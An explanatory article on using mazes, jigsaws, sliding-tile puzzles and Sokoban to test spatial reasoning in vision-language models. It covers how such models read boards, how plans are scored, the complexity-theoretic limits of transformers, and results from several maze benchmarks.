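# Mazes, jigsaws and sliding puzzles as tests of spatial reasoning in vision-language models

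## The puzzles and how a vision-language model attempts them

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. A user can give it a photograph, a chart or a drawing of a maze and ask a question, and it answers in text. Examples include OpenAI's GPT-6.1, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Alibaba's openly released Qwen3-VL. Many papers call these models "multimodal large language models".

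Researchers often use puzzles to test how well vision-language models reason about space, meaning where things are and what happens when they move. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) give three reasons in *Lost in the Grid*: the rules are short and explicit, every move has exactly one result, and a solver program can find the right answer for any board. Researchers can therefore check each step a model takes as well as its final answer, which is much harder with a question about a photograph of a street. Results vary widely between models. On one set of maze images, the best of the seven models in that paper solved 97.8% in a single reply and the weakest solved none.

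### The rules of the puzzles

A grid maze is a board of square cells, some open and some walls, with a start and a goal. The player moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right, and cannot enter a wall. The *state* of a puzzle is everything about it at one moment that determines which moves are legal next. In a maze, the only part of the state that changes is the player's position, because the walls stay put. Mazes test route finding, and the player can always undo a mistake by walking back.

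*Playing Games with Algorithms*, a survey of the mathematics of games and puzzles, describes a jigsaw as a set of square pieces that must together fill a given rectangle, where each side of a piece is straight or has a tab or pocket of a particular shape. The solver matches pieces by the shape of their edges or the picture printed on them, and can lay them in any order, with no route to find. In a simpler version for computers, a program cuts a picture into equal squares without tabs and shuffles them, so the solver has only the picture to go by. Nine squares allow 362,880 orderings.

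The 15-puzzle is the best-known sliding-tile puzzle. Fifteen numbered tiles sit in a 4×4 frame with one empty space, and the player slides neighbouring tiles into the space until the numbers are in order. The 8-puzzle is the same puzzle on a 3×3 frame. There are at most four legal moves at a time, and they change with every move because they depend on where the space is. Moving one tile to its correct position usually means disturbing others that were already in place. Sliding can produce about ten trillion arrangements, exactly half of those possible if the tiles could be lifted out and rearranged. The hardest take 80 moves to solve.

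Sliding-block puzzles have pieces of different sizes that get in each other's way. Klotski has ten blocks in a tray four cells wide and five high, with two cells empty, and the player has to bring the largest block to an exit at the bottom. The shortest solution takes 81 moves, if sliding one block to any place it can reach counts as one move. Rush Hour has cars two cells long and trucks three cells long on a 6×6 board. Each vehicle can only move forwards or backwards along its own line, and the aim is to get the red car out through a gap in the edge. A truck blocking the red car may be blocked by another car, so the player often has to work back through a chain of obstructions before the red car can move.

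In Sokoban, which Hiroyuki Imabayashi created in 1981, the player walks around a warehouse and pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player can push only one box at a time, only into a free cell, and can never pull. A box pushed into a corner is therefore stuck, and if that corner is not a target, the level can no longer be solved, which is called a *deadlock*. Sliding puzzles have no deadlocks, because the player can always slide a piece back. *Playing Games with Algorithms* collects the proofs that Rush Hour and Sokoban, on boards of any size, are PSPACE-complete, which means they are as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the puzzle.

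These puzzles are a small part of spatial testing. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, sorted existing benchmarks (standard test sets) by the kind of judgement involved and by how much reasoning it takes. The kinds range from the parts of a single object, through the arrangement of several objects and the measurement of distances, to changes that someone has to imagine, such as folding a flat pattern into a cube or seeing a room from the sofa. The amount of reasoning ranges from level 1, reading something directly from the picture, through single inferences and chains of them, to level 4, which includes path planning. Of the 38 entries in their table of benchmarks, 36 contain questions about how objects are arranged in a still scene, and only six contain imagined changes to an object. Puzzles go well beyond questions about arrangement,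 but a maze also involves the lower levels of reasoning. A model has to see a wall and infer that it blocks a move before it can chain moves together, so a "level 4" failure could come from any of these steps.

### From an image to a list of moves

The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides a vision-language model's work into three steps: encoding pixels and words as vectors (lists of numbers), reasoning over the vectors, and decoding the result into an output. Most current models consist of a vision encoder, a language model, and a small network connecting them, which many papers call a projector.

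The vision encoder is usually a Vision Transformer, a design that *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced. It cuts an image of H by W pixels into square patches P pixels wide, which gives N = HW/P² patches, and turns each patch into a vector. The vectors enter the network as a sequence, like the words of a sentence. Each carries a code for its place in the sequence, but at the start of training these codes hold no information about where the patches sit in the two-dimensional image. If the image is 56 patches wide, the network has to learn from examples that patch 57 lies directly below patch 1.

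The projector converts the encoder's output into vectors the language model can use. Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token by a vector. In LLaVA, the model presented in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the projector is a single matrix that gives image vectors the same length as word vectors. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a projector that is a two-layer network and also merges each 2×2 block of patches into one. The resulting vectors, called *visual tokens*, go into the language model's input "like the embedding of any other token", as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) says of the earlier Qwen2.5-VL.

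Models differ a lot in how finely this process samples a board. Qwen3-VL turns an 896×896-pixel image into 784 visual tokens, a 28×28 grid, according to *VTCBench* (2025). Google's Gemma 3 splits the same image into 4,096 patches but averages them down to 256 tokens, a 16×16 grid, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). A 4×4 maze that fills the image therefore gets 49 tokens per cell in Qwen3-VL and 16 in Gemma 3, which is plenty. A 20×20 maze gets about two per cell in Qwen3-VL and fewer than one in Gemma 3. A token is a long vector and can describe more than one cell, so this is not a hard limit, but a wall and a gap that share a token may already be blended when they reach the language model.

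Identifying a wall's row is a separate difficulty. Qwen3-VL gives the language model each visual token's horizontal and vertical position, but these positions are measured in tokens, and a row of the maze may be two tokens high or seven. To say that a wall is in the second row, the model has to find the rows in the picture and count them, a skill called *grid indexing*.

Liu and colleagues suspect a deeper problem. They argue that encoders of this kind learn to match images with descriptions, which favours naming things over geometry, and that the flattened sequence of tokens then preserves depth and orientation only weakly. Their argument is about three-dimensional scenes. A maze is flat and made of whole cells, so the point about depth does not apply, but the point about training might. Qwen3-VL's first training stage adjusts only the projector, using captions, pictures of known things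 and images of text. Exercises in locating objects come later.

The answer comes out one token at a time. If v stands for the visual tokens and t₁, …, tₙ for the tokens of the answer, the model assigns the answer the probability

p(t₁, …, tₙ | v) = p(t₁ | v) × p(t₂ | v, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | v, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁),

where every factor also depends on the user's prompt. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Nothing in this loop moves a piece on a board. After ten moves the model has the original picture and ten words, and has to work out from those where the player now stands. Nor can it take back a move it has written, which then influences everything that follows. Many recent models soften this by writing *reasoning tokens*, text for themselves that comes before the answer. There a model can try a route, notice a wall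 and start again, for as long as its token budget lasts.

### Four jobs in one small maze

Getting from the picture to a working plan involves four jobs:

- **Reading the board**: finding out what each cell contains and where the cell is.
- **Rule application**: working out what one move does to a given state, including whether something blocks it.
- **State tracking**: keeping the state correct over a series of moves.
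- **Planning**: choosing a series of legal moves that reaches the goal.

Zhang and colleagues test these skills with separate questions on the same kind of board. The model must name the object in a marked cell, give a cell's row and column, predict the result of one move, report the player's position after each of 5 to 20 given moves, and finally solve the whole puzzle.

Here is a 4×4 maze as a *text grid*, a board written out in characters. S is the start, G is the goal, # is a wall and a dot is an open cell. The same maze appears on the right with a number in every open cell.

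```
S#..        0  #  6  7
.#.#        1  #  5  #
...#        2  3  4  #
##.G        #  #  5  6
```

The numbers come from *breadth-first search*, the standard way for a program to find a shortest route. The program writes 0 in the start cell and 1 in every open cell next to it. It then writes 2 in every open cell that borders a 1 and has no number yet, and so on outwards. Because it numbers all the cells at one distance before starting on the next, each cell's number is the length of the shortest route to it. The goal gets a 6. To recover the route, the program walks back from the goal, each time to a neighbour whose number is one lower, and reverses the result: down, down, right, right, down, right. Only one neighbour qualifies at each step back, so this is the only shortest route. Its length, six moves, is the puzzle's *solution length*, the usual measure of difficulty.

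The method works for any puzzle with moves if states take the place of cells. This maze has ten states, but the 15-puzzle has ten trillion, so a program that plays it needs a more efficient method than numbering them all. In Sokoban, a state consists of the positions of the player and all the boxes. Zhang and colleagues still use breadth-first search to find their reference solutions for Sokoban boards with one to three boxes.

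Suppose that a model mistakes the wall at row 2, column 2 for open floor. The misread board has three shortest routes of six moves each: the true route and two that go through the wall. The model may well answer down, right, right, down, down, right. That plan is valid on the misread board and has the correct length, but its second move runs into the wall. If the model happens to choose the true route, its answer is correct and the misreading goes undetected. Liu and colleagues object more generally that accuracy scores cannot show whether the reasoning behind an answer was valid.

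The wrong answer is ambiguous too. A model that sees the wall but fails to apply the rule that walls stop the player could produce the same six words. Errors in the other two jobs tend to look different here. After down, down, right, the player is at row 3, column 2. A model that has lost count and places the player one column too far to the right will go down next, into the wall below the player's actual position. A model that does everything else correctly can still plan badly, by turning up from row 3, column 3 and following open cells into the dead end in the top right corner. That mistake adds a few steps in a maze, but a comparable one in Sokoban can make the puzzle unsolvable.

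### Ways of scoring a plan

Whether a plan counts as a success also depends on how the test scores it. The table shows three plans for the maze above: the true route, the route through the misread wall, and a route that reaches the goal after an unnecessary step up and back. The stored answer is the true route.

| Plan | "How many moves does the shortest route take?" | Exact match | Moves that agree with the stored answer | Replay | Shortest solution required |
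| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| down, down, right, right, down, right | right (6) | right | 6 of 6 | solved | pass |
| down, right, right, down, down, right | right (6) | wrong | 4 of 6 | hits a wall | fail |
| down, down, right, right, up, down, down, right | wrong (8) | wrong | 4 of 6 | solved | fail |

The question about length is typical of multiple-choice tests, and the misread plan still leads to the correct answer. With four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time. If the options are whole routes, a model can follow each one and reject those that hit a wall, which requires applying rules and tracking state but not searching for a route.

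Exact match compares the model's text with one stored answer. That is fair for this maze, which has only one shortest route. But an empty 4×4 board has 20 shortest routes between opposite corners, so exact match would mark 19 correct answers wrong. Partial credit for each move that matches the stored answer does not solve this. In the table, it gives the same score to a plan that reaches the goal and a plan that does not.

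*Replay scoring* avoids the problem by running the model's moves through the game engine to see whether they are legal and reach the goal. The scorer must still decide how to treat blocked moves. For example, the plan "right, down, down, right, right, down, right" first hits the wall beside the start, then follows the correct route. It succeeds if the engine leaves the player in place and continues, but fails if the engine stops at the first illegal move. The total number of moves also needs a limit. Zhang and colleagues allow three times the length of the reference solution, or 18 moves for a six-move solution. They also record whether each Sokoban attempt solved the puzzle, reached a deadlock, ran out of moves, never moved a box, or had no readable plan, which can show that two models scoring zero failed in different ways.

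Some tests accept only a shortest solution, so the detour in the table would fail instead of pass. This is stricter than most human players would expect, and a model can score much lower under this rule without being any worse at reaching goals. Success weighted by path length, a robot navigation metric that Liu and colleagues include in their list, is a compromise. The score for each puzzle is S × L / max(P, L), where S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, L is the length of the shortest route and P is the length of the route taken. The detour scores 6/8, or 0.75. Which solution is shortest also depends on how moves are counted. In Sokoban, the solution with the fewest pushes need not be the one with the fewest steps, and Klotski takes more than 81 moves if every one-cell slide counts separately.

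Tests also differ in how often the model sees the board. In a *single-turn* test, the model gives its whole plan in one reply. In an *interactive* test, it gives a few moves at a time, at most three in the main experiments of Zhang and colleagues, and sees the new board after each reply. Interactive play removes most of the state tracking and lets the model recover from a misreading, although the model still cannot undo a bad push in Sokoban. Scores from the two kinds of test are therefore not comparable.

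Finally, a score means little unless it is compared with what a player with no understanding would get. In the single-turn setting of that paper, random moves solve 7.4% of the mazes but only 0.5% of the Sokoban levels. The single-move questions in Sokoban have five possible outcomes (a walk, a push and three kinds of blocked move), so random guessing scores 20%. But a model can score up to 40% without ever predicting a blocked move, and so without taking walls into account.

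## What the puzzles demand in theory

Complexity theory studies how the work of solving a problem grows with the size of the input. To apply it to puzzles, theorists let the board be any size. The 15-puzzle becomes a puzzle with n² − 1 tiles on an n×n board, and the Rush Hour grid can be made larger in the same way. Puzzles that look about equally simple differ enormously in how quickly the work grows with the board.

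### How hard each puzzle is

Mazes are the easiest of the three puzzles. Breadth-first search numbers each open cell once and checks at most four neighbours per cell, so it finds a shortest route in time linear in the number of cells. A 20×20 maze needs at most 1,600 checks. Solving a maze is therefore well inside P, the class of problems that a program can solve in *polynomial time*, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size.

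A program that only has to decide whether a route exists also needs hardly any memory. A walker who keeps one hand on the wall will get from one opening in a maze's outer wall to another, if any route connects them, and has to remember only a position or two. *Grid Graph Reachability Problems*, by Allender, Barrington and colleagues, turns this rule into a formal construction that works wherever the start and goal lie, using memory proportional to the logarithm of the number of cells. Problems that can be solved with so little memory form the class L.

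The 15-puzzle has exactly 16!/2, or 10,461,394,944,000, reachable states. Parity rules out the other half of the 16! arrangements. Every slide swaps the space with one tile, so the number of swaps separating the arrangement from the solved one changes between even and odd. If the frame is coloured like a chessboard, every slide also moves the space to a square of the other colour. These two changes always happen together, so an arrangement that differs from the solved one in only one of these respects can't be reached.

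Finding *some* solution to a sliding puzzle is easy, because a program can put the tiles in place row by row. On an n×n board, each tile travels at most about 2n squares and each square of travel takes a few slides, so placing all n² tiles takes a number of slides proportional to n³. Finding a shortest solution is much harder. Ratner and Warmuth proved that it is NP-hard in *The (n²-1)-Puzzle and Related Relocation Problems* (1990). A polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem would give one for every problem in NP, the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. On large boards, a test that accepts only shortest solutions therefore sets a far harder problem than one that replays the moves and accepts any solution.

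Demaine and Demaine showed in *Jigsaw Puzzles, Edge Matching, and Polyomino Packing* (2007) that jigsaws are NP-complete. A finished jigsaw can be checked quickly by looking at every join, but finding the solution is hard when joins are ambiguous. If each tab fitted only one pocket, a solver could try the loose pieces one after another and never have to undo a placement. When several pieces fit equally well, a wrong one may cause no trouble until much later, and the solver then has to remove every piece placed since. A shuffled photograph mostly lacks this ambiguity because the picture continues across each correct join, so a model that fails on one is more likely to have trouble comparing edges than searching.

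Sliding-block puzzles in general are PSPACE-complete, like Rush Hour and Sokoban. PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with polynomial memory, sets no limit on time and contains all of NP. The proofs build a kind of computer out of the pieces:

- **Rush Hour.** Flake and Baum (2002), in *Rush Hour is PSPACE-complete*, arranged cars so that each can move only after the one before it has moved, which sends a signal across the car park, and found a way for two such lines to cross.
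- **Sliding blocks.** Hearn and Demaine, in *PSPACE-Completeness of Sliding-Block Puzzles and Other Problems*, started from an abstract machine made of arrows that meet at junctions. Each arrow has a weight of 1 or 2, the arrows pointing into a junction must weigh at least 2 in total, and a move reverses one arrow. Whether a given arrow can ever turn round is a PSPACE-complete question. They then built the junctions from blocks, and blocks of a single size, 1×2, were enough.
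- **Sokoban.** Culberson, in *Sokoban is PSPACE-complete*, designed warehouses that imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with a finite tape. The level has a solution exactly when the machine halts and accepts its input.

Solutions to Sokoban and Rush Hour can grow exponentially with the size of the board. A Sokoban board can simulate a machine whose tape has n cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. The tape can pass through 2ⁿ different contents before the machine halts, and the player has to push boxes for every step. A language model has to write out its plan move by move, so on such boards even a perfect model would run out of tokens before it finished the answer. Both puzzles are PSPACE-complete, but this classification does not account for deadlocks, which matter in Sokoban because players often cannot undo a move, as they always can in Rush Hour.

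A board of fixed size has a fixed number of states, and a program can often search them all, so these theorems don't make a 6×6 board hard. The 8-puzzle has only 181,440 states. *Solving Rush Hour, the Puzzle* (Fogleman, 2018) drew on an earlier study that had explored the entire configuration space of the 6×6 game. The theorems also describe the hardest boards of each size, and the boards that a test generator produces at random may be much easier. PSPACE-completeness is a reason to expect that no solver, whether a model or a program, will stay fast as the boards grow, but it doesn't explain why a model fails on a card from the Rush Hour box.

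Some papers on puzzles also give a minimum running time. Zanden (2020) derived one for packing polyominoes (shapes made of joined squares), a problem that Demaine and Demaine showed to be equivalent to jigsaws. His bound assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard problem about logical formulas, takes exponential time. OpenAI refuted the conjecture in October 2026 with a faster algorithm, as *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains on the blog Computational Complexity. Bounds that assumed the hypothesis are now unproven, although they may still be true. The NP and PSPACE results above don't depend on it, and P versus NP remains open.

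### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Most current language models are transformers, networks that process their input in layers. Within a layer, all the tokens exchange information and update their vectors at the same time. Designers fix the number of layers when they build the model, typically 32 for a small model and 80 for a large one. A *pass* is one trip through the layers, from the input to the next token. A longer input increases the amount of parallel computation in a pass but not the number of sequential steps.

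Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) formalized this observation in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. They proved that if a transformer stores numbers with a precision proportional to the logarithm of the input length, a simple kind of circuit can reproduce one pass through it. The circuit consists of threshold gates, each of which counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a set number. The number of gates may grow polynomially with the input length, but the circuit's depth, the longest chain of gates from input to output, stays constant. Problems that such circuits can solve form the class TC⁰. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of later work, finds that essentially all known results for transformers that don't write out intermediate steps still put them inside TC⁰. An image encoder adds only a fixed number of layers, so the argument also applies to vision-language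 models.

The usual example of a problem beyond one pass is *graph connectivity*, deciding whether a path joins two points in a network. A maze is a network whose points lie on a grid, and this restriction may make the problem easier. Allender and colleagues showed that deciding whether a maze has a route is still at least as hard as every problem in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve with gates of at most two inputs. If NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, as most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved, then the maze problem lies outside TC⁰, and no transformer of fixed depth can solve it in one pass for mazes of every size.

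The difficulty of a maze also depends on its shape. *Searching constant width mazes captures the AC0 hierarchy* (Barrington, Lu and colleagues, 1997) showed that constant-depth circuits can handle mazes of any length if the width is fixed, though wider mazes need deeper circuits. A single pass may therefore be enough for a long, thin maze but not for a square one with the same number of cells.

These theorems are about yes-or-no questions, but a model has to produce moves. Suppose it writes no reasoning tokens, so its first output is its first move. Take any maze M and build a larger one around it. From the start, going left leads into M, and M's exit leads to the goal. Going right leads to the goal through a corridor longer than any route through M. The shortest route then begins with "left" if M has a way through and with "right" if it does not. Choosing the first move of the shortest route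 is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether M has a way through, and the model has to do it in one pass.

If the test accepted any route, a model could pass without working out whether M is open, because it could always go right and follow the corridor. M is closed exactly when an unbroken line of wall separates its entrance from its exit. Allender and colleagues use this to build a second maze whose passages follow M's walls, so the second maze is open exactly when M is closed. When the second maze replaces the corridor, only one of the two directions leads to the goal.

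Later moves in a corridor are easier. The model reads its own earlier moves as input and can find the player's position by counting, which threshold gates do well. The column is the starting column plus the number of moves right minus the number of moves left. But the model can't use the moves it writes for intermediate work, because each one is already part of the answer. So a model that answers a maze without reasoning tokens should follow corridors well and go wrong at junctions, especially where the wrong branch is long. It should also go wrong more often as boards get larger.

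The counting method fails once a move is blocked, since the player stays put while the count goes up. It also fails for sliding tiles, because order matters. A series of slides that brings the empty space back to its corner rearranges the tiles, and the result of two such series generally depends on which comes first. Even with only five objects, combining a long list of rearrangements is as hard as any problem in NC¹, and the 15-puzzle has fifteen. Under the same assumption about NC¹, one pass is not enough to work out where the tiles end up after an arbitrarily long list of slides, even on the ordinary 4×4 board.

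### How far depth reaches

Merrill and Sabharwal warned in 2022 that their limits are asymptotic and that a transformer might solve such problems easily when the input is small. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, worked out what "small" could mean for graph connectivity. They designed a network that first records which pairs of points are at most one step apart. If A is within one step of K, and K within one step of B, then A is within two steps of B. The next round covers four steps, then eight, and so on. Each doubling takes two layers and the remaining work takes 18, so d layers are enough for a network of n points if

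18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ ≤ d.

This allows 128 points with 32 layers, enough to cover every cell of an 11×11 maze, and 2.1 billion with 80 layers. The 4×4 maze in the previous section has ten open cells and would need 26 layers.

These figures show that suitable weights exist, but training may never find them. The design also takes a table of which points touch as its input, and it needs n³ blank tokens as working space, where n is the number of points. An 11×11 maze would need about 1.8 million. A model that answers straight from a picture has neither the table nor the blank tokens. The figures do rule out the popular inference that a model must fail on a small maze because transformers cannot compute connectivity.

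Merrill and Sabharwal also tested what transformers learn, using the problem of combining rearrangements of five objects. They trained networks of 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences and measured how many rearrangements each could combine with at least 95% accuracy. For the best networks at each depth, the number of layers d and the number of rearrangements n fitted d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8, so a 6-layer network can combine about 23 rearrangements and a 24-layer network about 313. Making a 6-layer network wider helped far less, as each doubling of the width added only about seven rearrangements. Depth therefore seems to be what limits state tracking in one pass, at least in small networks trained only on this task.

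### What written steps add

Reasoning tokens, also called a *chain of thought*, let a model carry out more sequential steps than its fixed depth allows in one pass. Each token the model writes becomes part of the next input, so the network can build on what it has already worked out. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that how much this helps depends on the number of reasoning steps. Let n be the length of the input.

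Taking steps in proportion to log n adds little or nothing. With steps in proportion to n, a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine, which reads symbols one at a time and moves between a fixed set of states. A player moving around a given maze is such a machine, even when walls block some moves, and so is the 15-puzzle. With polynomially many steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. The constructions use a slightly idealised form of attention and, like the doubling network, show what some set of weights could do.

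In theory, a model can determine whether a maze has a route if its number of reasoning steps is proportional to n², where n is the input length, because that is enough to run a linear-time algorithm for connectivity. Doubling the sides of a square maze quadruples its cells and multiplies that number of steps by 16, which would soon exceed a token limit, but a model may need far fewer. A written breadth-first search takes about one entry per open cell, provided that the model gets each entry right in a single pass. Either way, the amount of reasoning should grow with the number of cells the model has to explore, even when the route is short. Researchers can check this by running one model on the same mazes with and without reasoning tokens.

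If P and NP differ, no transformer limited to polynomially many steps can always find a shortest solution to the n×n version of the 15-puzzle, and if P and PSPACE differ, none can solve every Sokoban level. These restrictions come from the limit on tokens rather than the architecture, because a transformer with unlimited steps can simulate any Turing machine.

### How errors compound

Real models, unlike the flawless networks considered so far, make mistakes, and longer solutions give them more chances to do so. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, errors at different steps are independent, and the model never corrects one. The chance that all n steps are right is then pⁿ. The table gives this probability for a 6-move maze, for solutions of 20 and 50 moves, and for the 81 moves of Klotski.

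| Accuracy per step | 6 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | 81 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.005 | 0.0002 |
| 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

A model with 99% accuracy per step would fail on more than half of its attempts at Klotski, and a small gain in accuracy would raise its score substantially. A low score on long puzzles therefore does not necessarily mean that the model cannot apply the rules at all. But the assumptions behind the formula rarely hold, and the actual success rate can be higher or lower than it predicts.

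When a model's accuracy per step differs between boards, its success rate is always higher than the formula predicts from its average accuracy. Suppose a model makes no errors on half the boards and gets 90% of steps right on the other half, perhaps because it has misread some of the walls. Its average accuracy is 95%, for which the formula predicts a success rate of 0.36 over 20 steps. The true rate is (1 + 0.9^20)/2, or 0.56.

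Differences in difficulty between the steps of a single solution have the opposite effect. A 20-step maze route might have 18 forced moves along corridors, which the model always gets right, and two junctions, where it is right half the time. The average accuracy per step is again 95%, but the success rate is only 25%. The success rate here depends more on the number of junctions than on the number of moves.

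Reasoning tokens also make it possible for a model to correct its errors. If it corrects a fraction c of them, its effective accuracy per step rises from p to p + (1 − p)c. With p = 0.95 and c = 0.8, that is 0.99, and the success rate over 20 steps rises from 0.36 to 0.82. Some errors, such as a wrong turn in a maze under replay scoring, need no correction, so the same error rate can lower the success rate less there than in Sokoban.

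In the formula, p should be the model's accuracy at each step when every earlier step was correct. After its first mistake, a model is often working from a wrong state and makes more mistakes. An average over all steps includes those later mistakes, so using it as p makes long solutions look less achievable than they are.

Scores at several solution lengths can help tell these cases apart. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, pⁿ is a straight line sloping down. A curve that levels off suggests the model handles some boards reliably and others badly, and a sudden drop at a particular length suggests a limit such as the depth of the network or the token budget. A downward trend alone does little to distinguish the causes. Merrill and Sabharwal cite a 2023 finding by Dziri and colleagues that GPT-4 did worse on problems with longer chains of dependent steps, and either compounding errors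 or limited depth could produce that result.

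## Text-only tests of long rule-following

The tests in this section give the model its puzzle as text, so misread pixels can't explain a failure. The model still has to apply the rules, track the state and plan. It can also misread the text, because it receives a grid as a stream of characters and has to work out the rows and columns. Every model below dates from 2025 or earlier, so the kinds of mistakes they made are of more lasting interest than the board sizes at which they failed.

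### How the maze is written down

A program can write a maze as a text grid or as a list of connected cells, with entries such as "(0,0) <--> (0,1)". *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats on 50 mazes of each size from 5×5 to 9×9. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 86% of the 5×5 mazes from the list but only 34% from the text grid. At 7×7 it solved 80% from the list and 16% from the grid. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-Chat showed similar gaps, while GPT-5-mini did about equally badly with both formats. Without the request for reasoning, Gemini solved only 8% of the 5×5 mazes from the list, and Claude Haiku solved none.

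A list states every legal move, so the model doesn't have to work them out. The scores on text grids are harder to trust. At 5×5, all four models scored between 26% and 34% on the grids, although their scores on the lists ranged from 30% to 86%. The narrow range on the grids looks more like a ceiling in the test than a shared weakness. The sample grid that Li and colleagues print has walls on both sides of its corner goal, so no route reaches it. It may be only an illustration, but any test grids with the same fault would have had no solution.

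In *Lost in Aggregation*, Jiang, Luo and Meng (2026) found the same ranking of formats with a simpler list that names only the open cells. On mazes from 3×3 to 7×7, three models averaged 34% with the list, 27% with a description in sentences and 15% with a text grid.

Li and colleagues also asked four questions about distances in one maze in a single prompt, with the fourth identical to the first. Gemini and GPT-5-mini worked out the repeated answer from scratch. Claude Haiku often referred back to its earlier analysis, and DeepSeek gave a short answer with little reasoning. Li and colleagues conclude that models treat each question separately and build up no knowledge of the maze. That seems too strong, because two of the four models did not repeat their work, and repeating it is only weak evidence that a model lacks a map.

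### From single questions to a whole route

Jiang and colleagues studied where in the process a model goes wrong. They generated 1,050 mazes, from 3×3 to 30×30, in which only one route joins any two cells, so every junction has one correct branch. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B received the list of open cells, reasoned step by step and then gave the whole route in one reply. DeepSeek-V3 solved 96% of the 3×3 mazes, 6% at 10×10 and none at larger sizes. The other two had fallen to 2% or below by 7×7.

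The same models also answered multiple-choice questions about these mazes. Jiang and colleagues sort the questions into a fine level (the cells next to the player), a meso level (junctions and dead ends) and a macro level (the overall direction of the goal).

| Level | Question | Guessing | Average score, 3×3 to 30×30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine | Which directions are open from this cell? | 25% | 32–56% |
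| Meso | Is this cell a dead end? | 50% | 50–64% |
| Macro | Which overall heading is right from here? | 25% | 42–67% |
| Meso and macro | Which branch of this junction leads to the goal? | 25% | 67%, falling to about 40% |

At 10×10, the models solved between 0% and 6% of the mazes but still scored roughly 30–75% on the separate questions, and their average scores on those questions held up in much larger mazes. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models have the individual skills but fail to combine them over a long plan, a failure they call aggregation.

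The scores support only part of this. At 10×10, the three models picked the right set of open directions 34–38% of the time, not far above guessing, and their average on dead ends was sometimes no better than chance. Models this inaccurate about local surroundings would fail to navigate the maze even if they combined what they knew perfectly. Compounding errors also account for most of the collapse. A 10×10 route passes about 5.5 junctions, and the models answered 48% of the isolated junction questions correctly. If their success at each junction were independent, they would solve 0.48^5.5, or about 2%, of the mazes, which is what Jiang and colleagues observed.

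They argue that more than compounding is involved because the models chose correctly less often at junctions along a route than at the same kind of junction in isolation (30% against 48% in 10×10 mazes, and 12% against 40% in 30×30 mazes). But these mazes have no loops, so the only way to reach the goal after a wrong turn is to go back, and the models successfully backed out of a dead end at most 2% of the time. Every later junction on the wrong branch counts as another error, and larger mazes have more of these junctions, so at least some of the widening gap comes from counting a single mistake several times.

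A small trial with OpenAI's o3-mini, set to low reasoning effort, provides better evidence. At 20×20 it named the open directions almost perfectly and got the heading right 88% of the time, yet it solved no mazes of 15×15 or larger. It was weakest on the junction question, where its accuracy fell from 63% to 43% as the mazes grew. Answering that question requires searching the maze beyond the junction, which the theory in the previous section suggests is the computationally demanding part. Without that search, knowing which cells are open and roughly where the goal lies is not enough to find a route.

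The first errors in 1,484 failed routes fit this account. Jiang and colleagues attribute 59% of them to the meso level, mostly wrong branches, 39% to the fine level and 1% to the overall heading. The most common fine error was a jump to a cell that does not touch the current one. Such jumps rose from 8% of moves at 3×3 to 38% at 20×20, while moves into walls never exceeded 8%. The models had lost track of where they were, but they could read the input well, listing the open cells of a given row with 92–100% accuracy at every size.

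In a last experiment, a program walked the corridors, backed out of dead ends and consulted the model only at junctions, which the prompt labelled as such. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 0% to 80% on 10×10 mazes and from 0% to 70% on 15×15 mazes, but was close to zero at 30×30. When the prompt did not label junctions and the program did not back out of dead ends, GPT-4o solved only 4% of the 10×10 mazes. A program that remembers dead ends can solve any of these mazes without a model by trying each branch in turn, so the improvement mostly reflects how much of the search the program had taken over.

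### Moving one step at a time

*MazeEval* (Einarsson, 2025) tests interactive play, with the model moving one cell at a time. Before each move, the model receives its coordinates, the goal's coordinates, the distance to the wall in each direction, and a record of every cell it has visited and the distances it was given there. It never gets a map, so it has to explore. A run fails if the model visits one cell ten times or makes more than 3n² moves in an n×n maze.

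These limits are generous, since a player who always tries an unvisited neighbour first, and otherwise backtracks, visits no cell more than four times and needs fewer than 2n² moves. Einarsson tested eight models on five mazes of each size from 5×5 to 15×15, and seven of them did much worse on larger mazes. GPT-4o, two smaller OpenAI models and Gemini 2.5 Flash struggled beyond 7×7, and most of them solved no 9×9 mazes. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did well up to 8×8 or 9×9 before dropping sharply.

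Every failure was a loop, in which the model returned to the same cell until it reached the limit of ten visits. The test could hardly have recorded any other kind of failure, because a player wandering between a few cells reaches that limit long before the limit on moves. The models applied the rule about walls, averaging only 0.8 collisions in failed runs. The test also gave them their position, but they did not use the written record to avoid places they had already explored. Claude Opus 4 backtracked about 7 times per 5×5 maze and 69 times per 12×12 maze.

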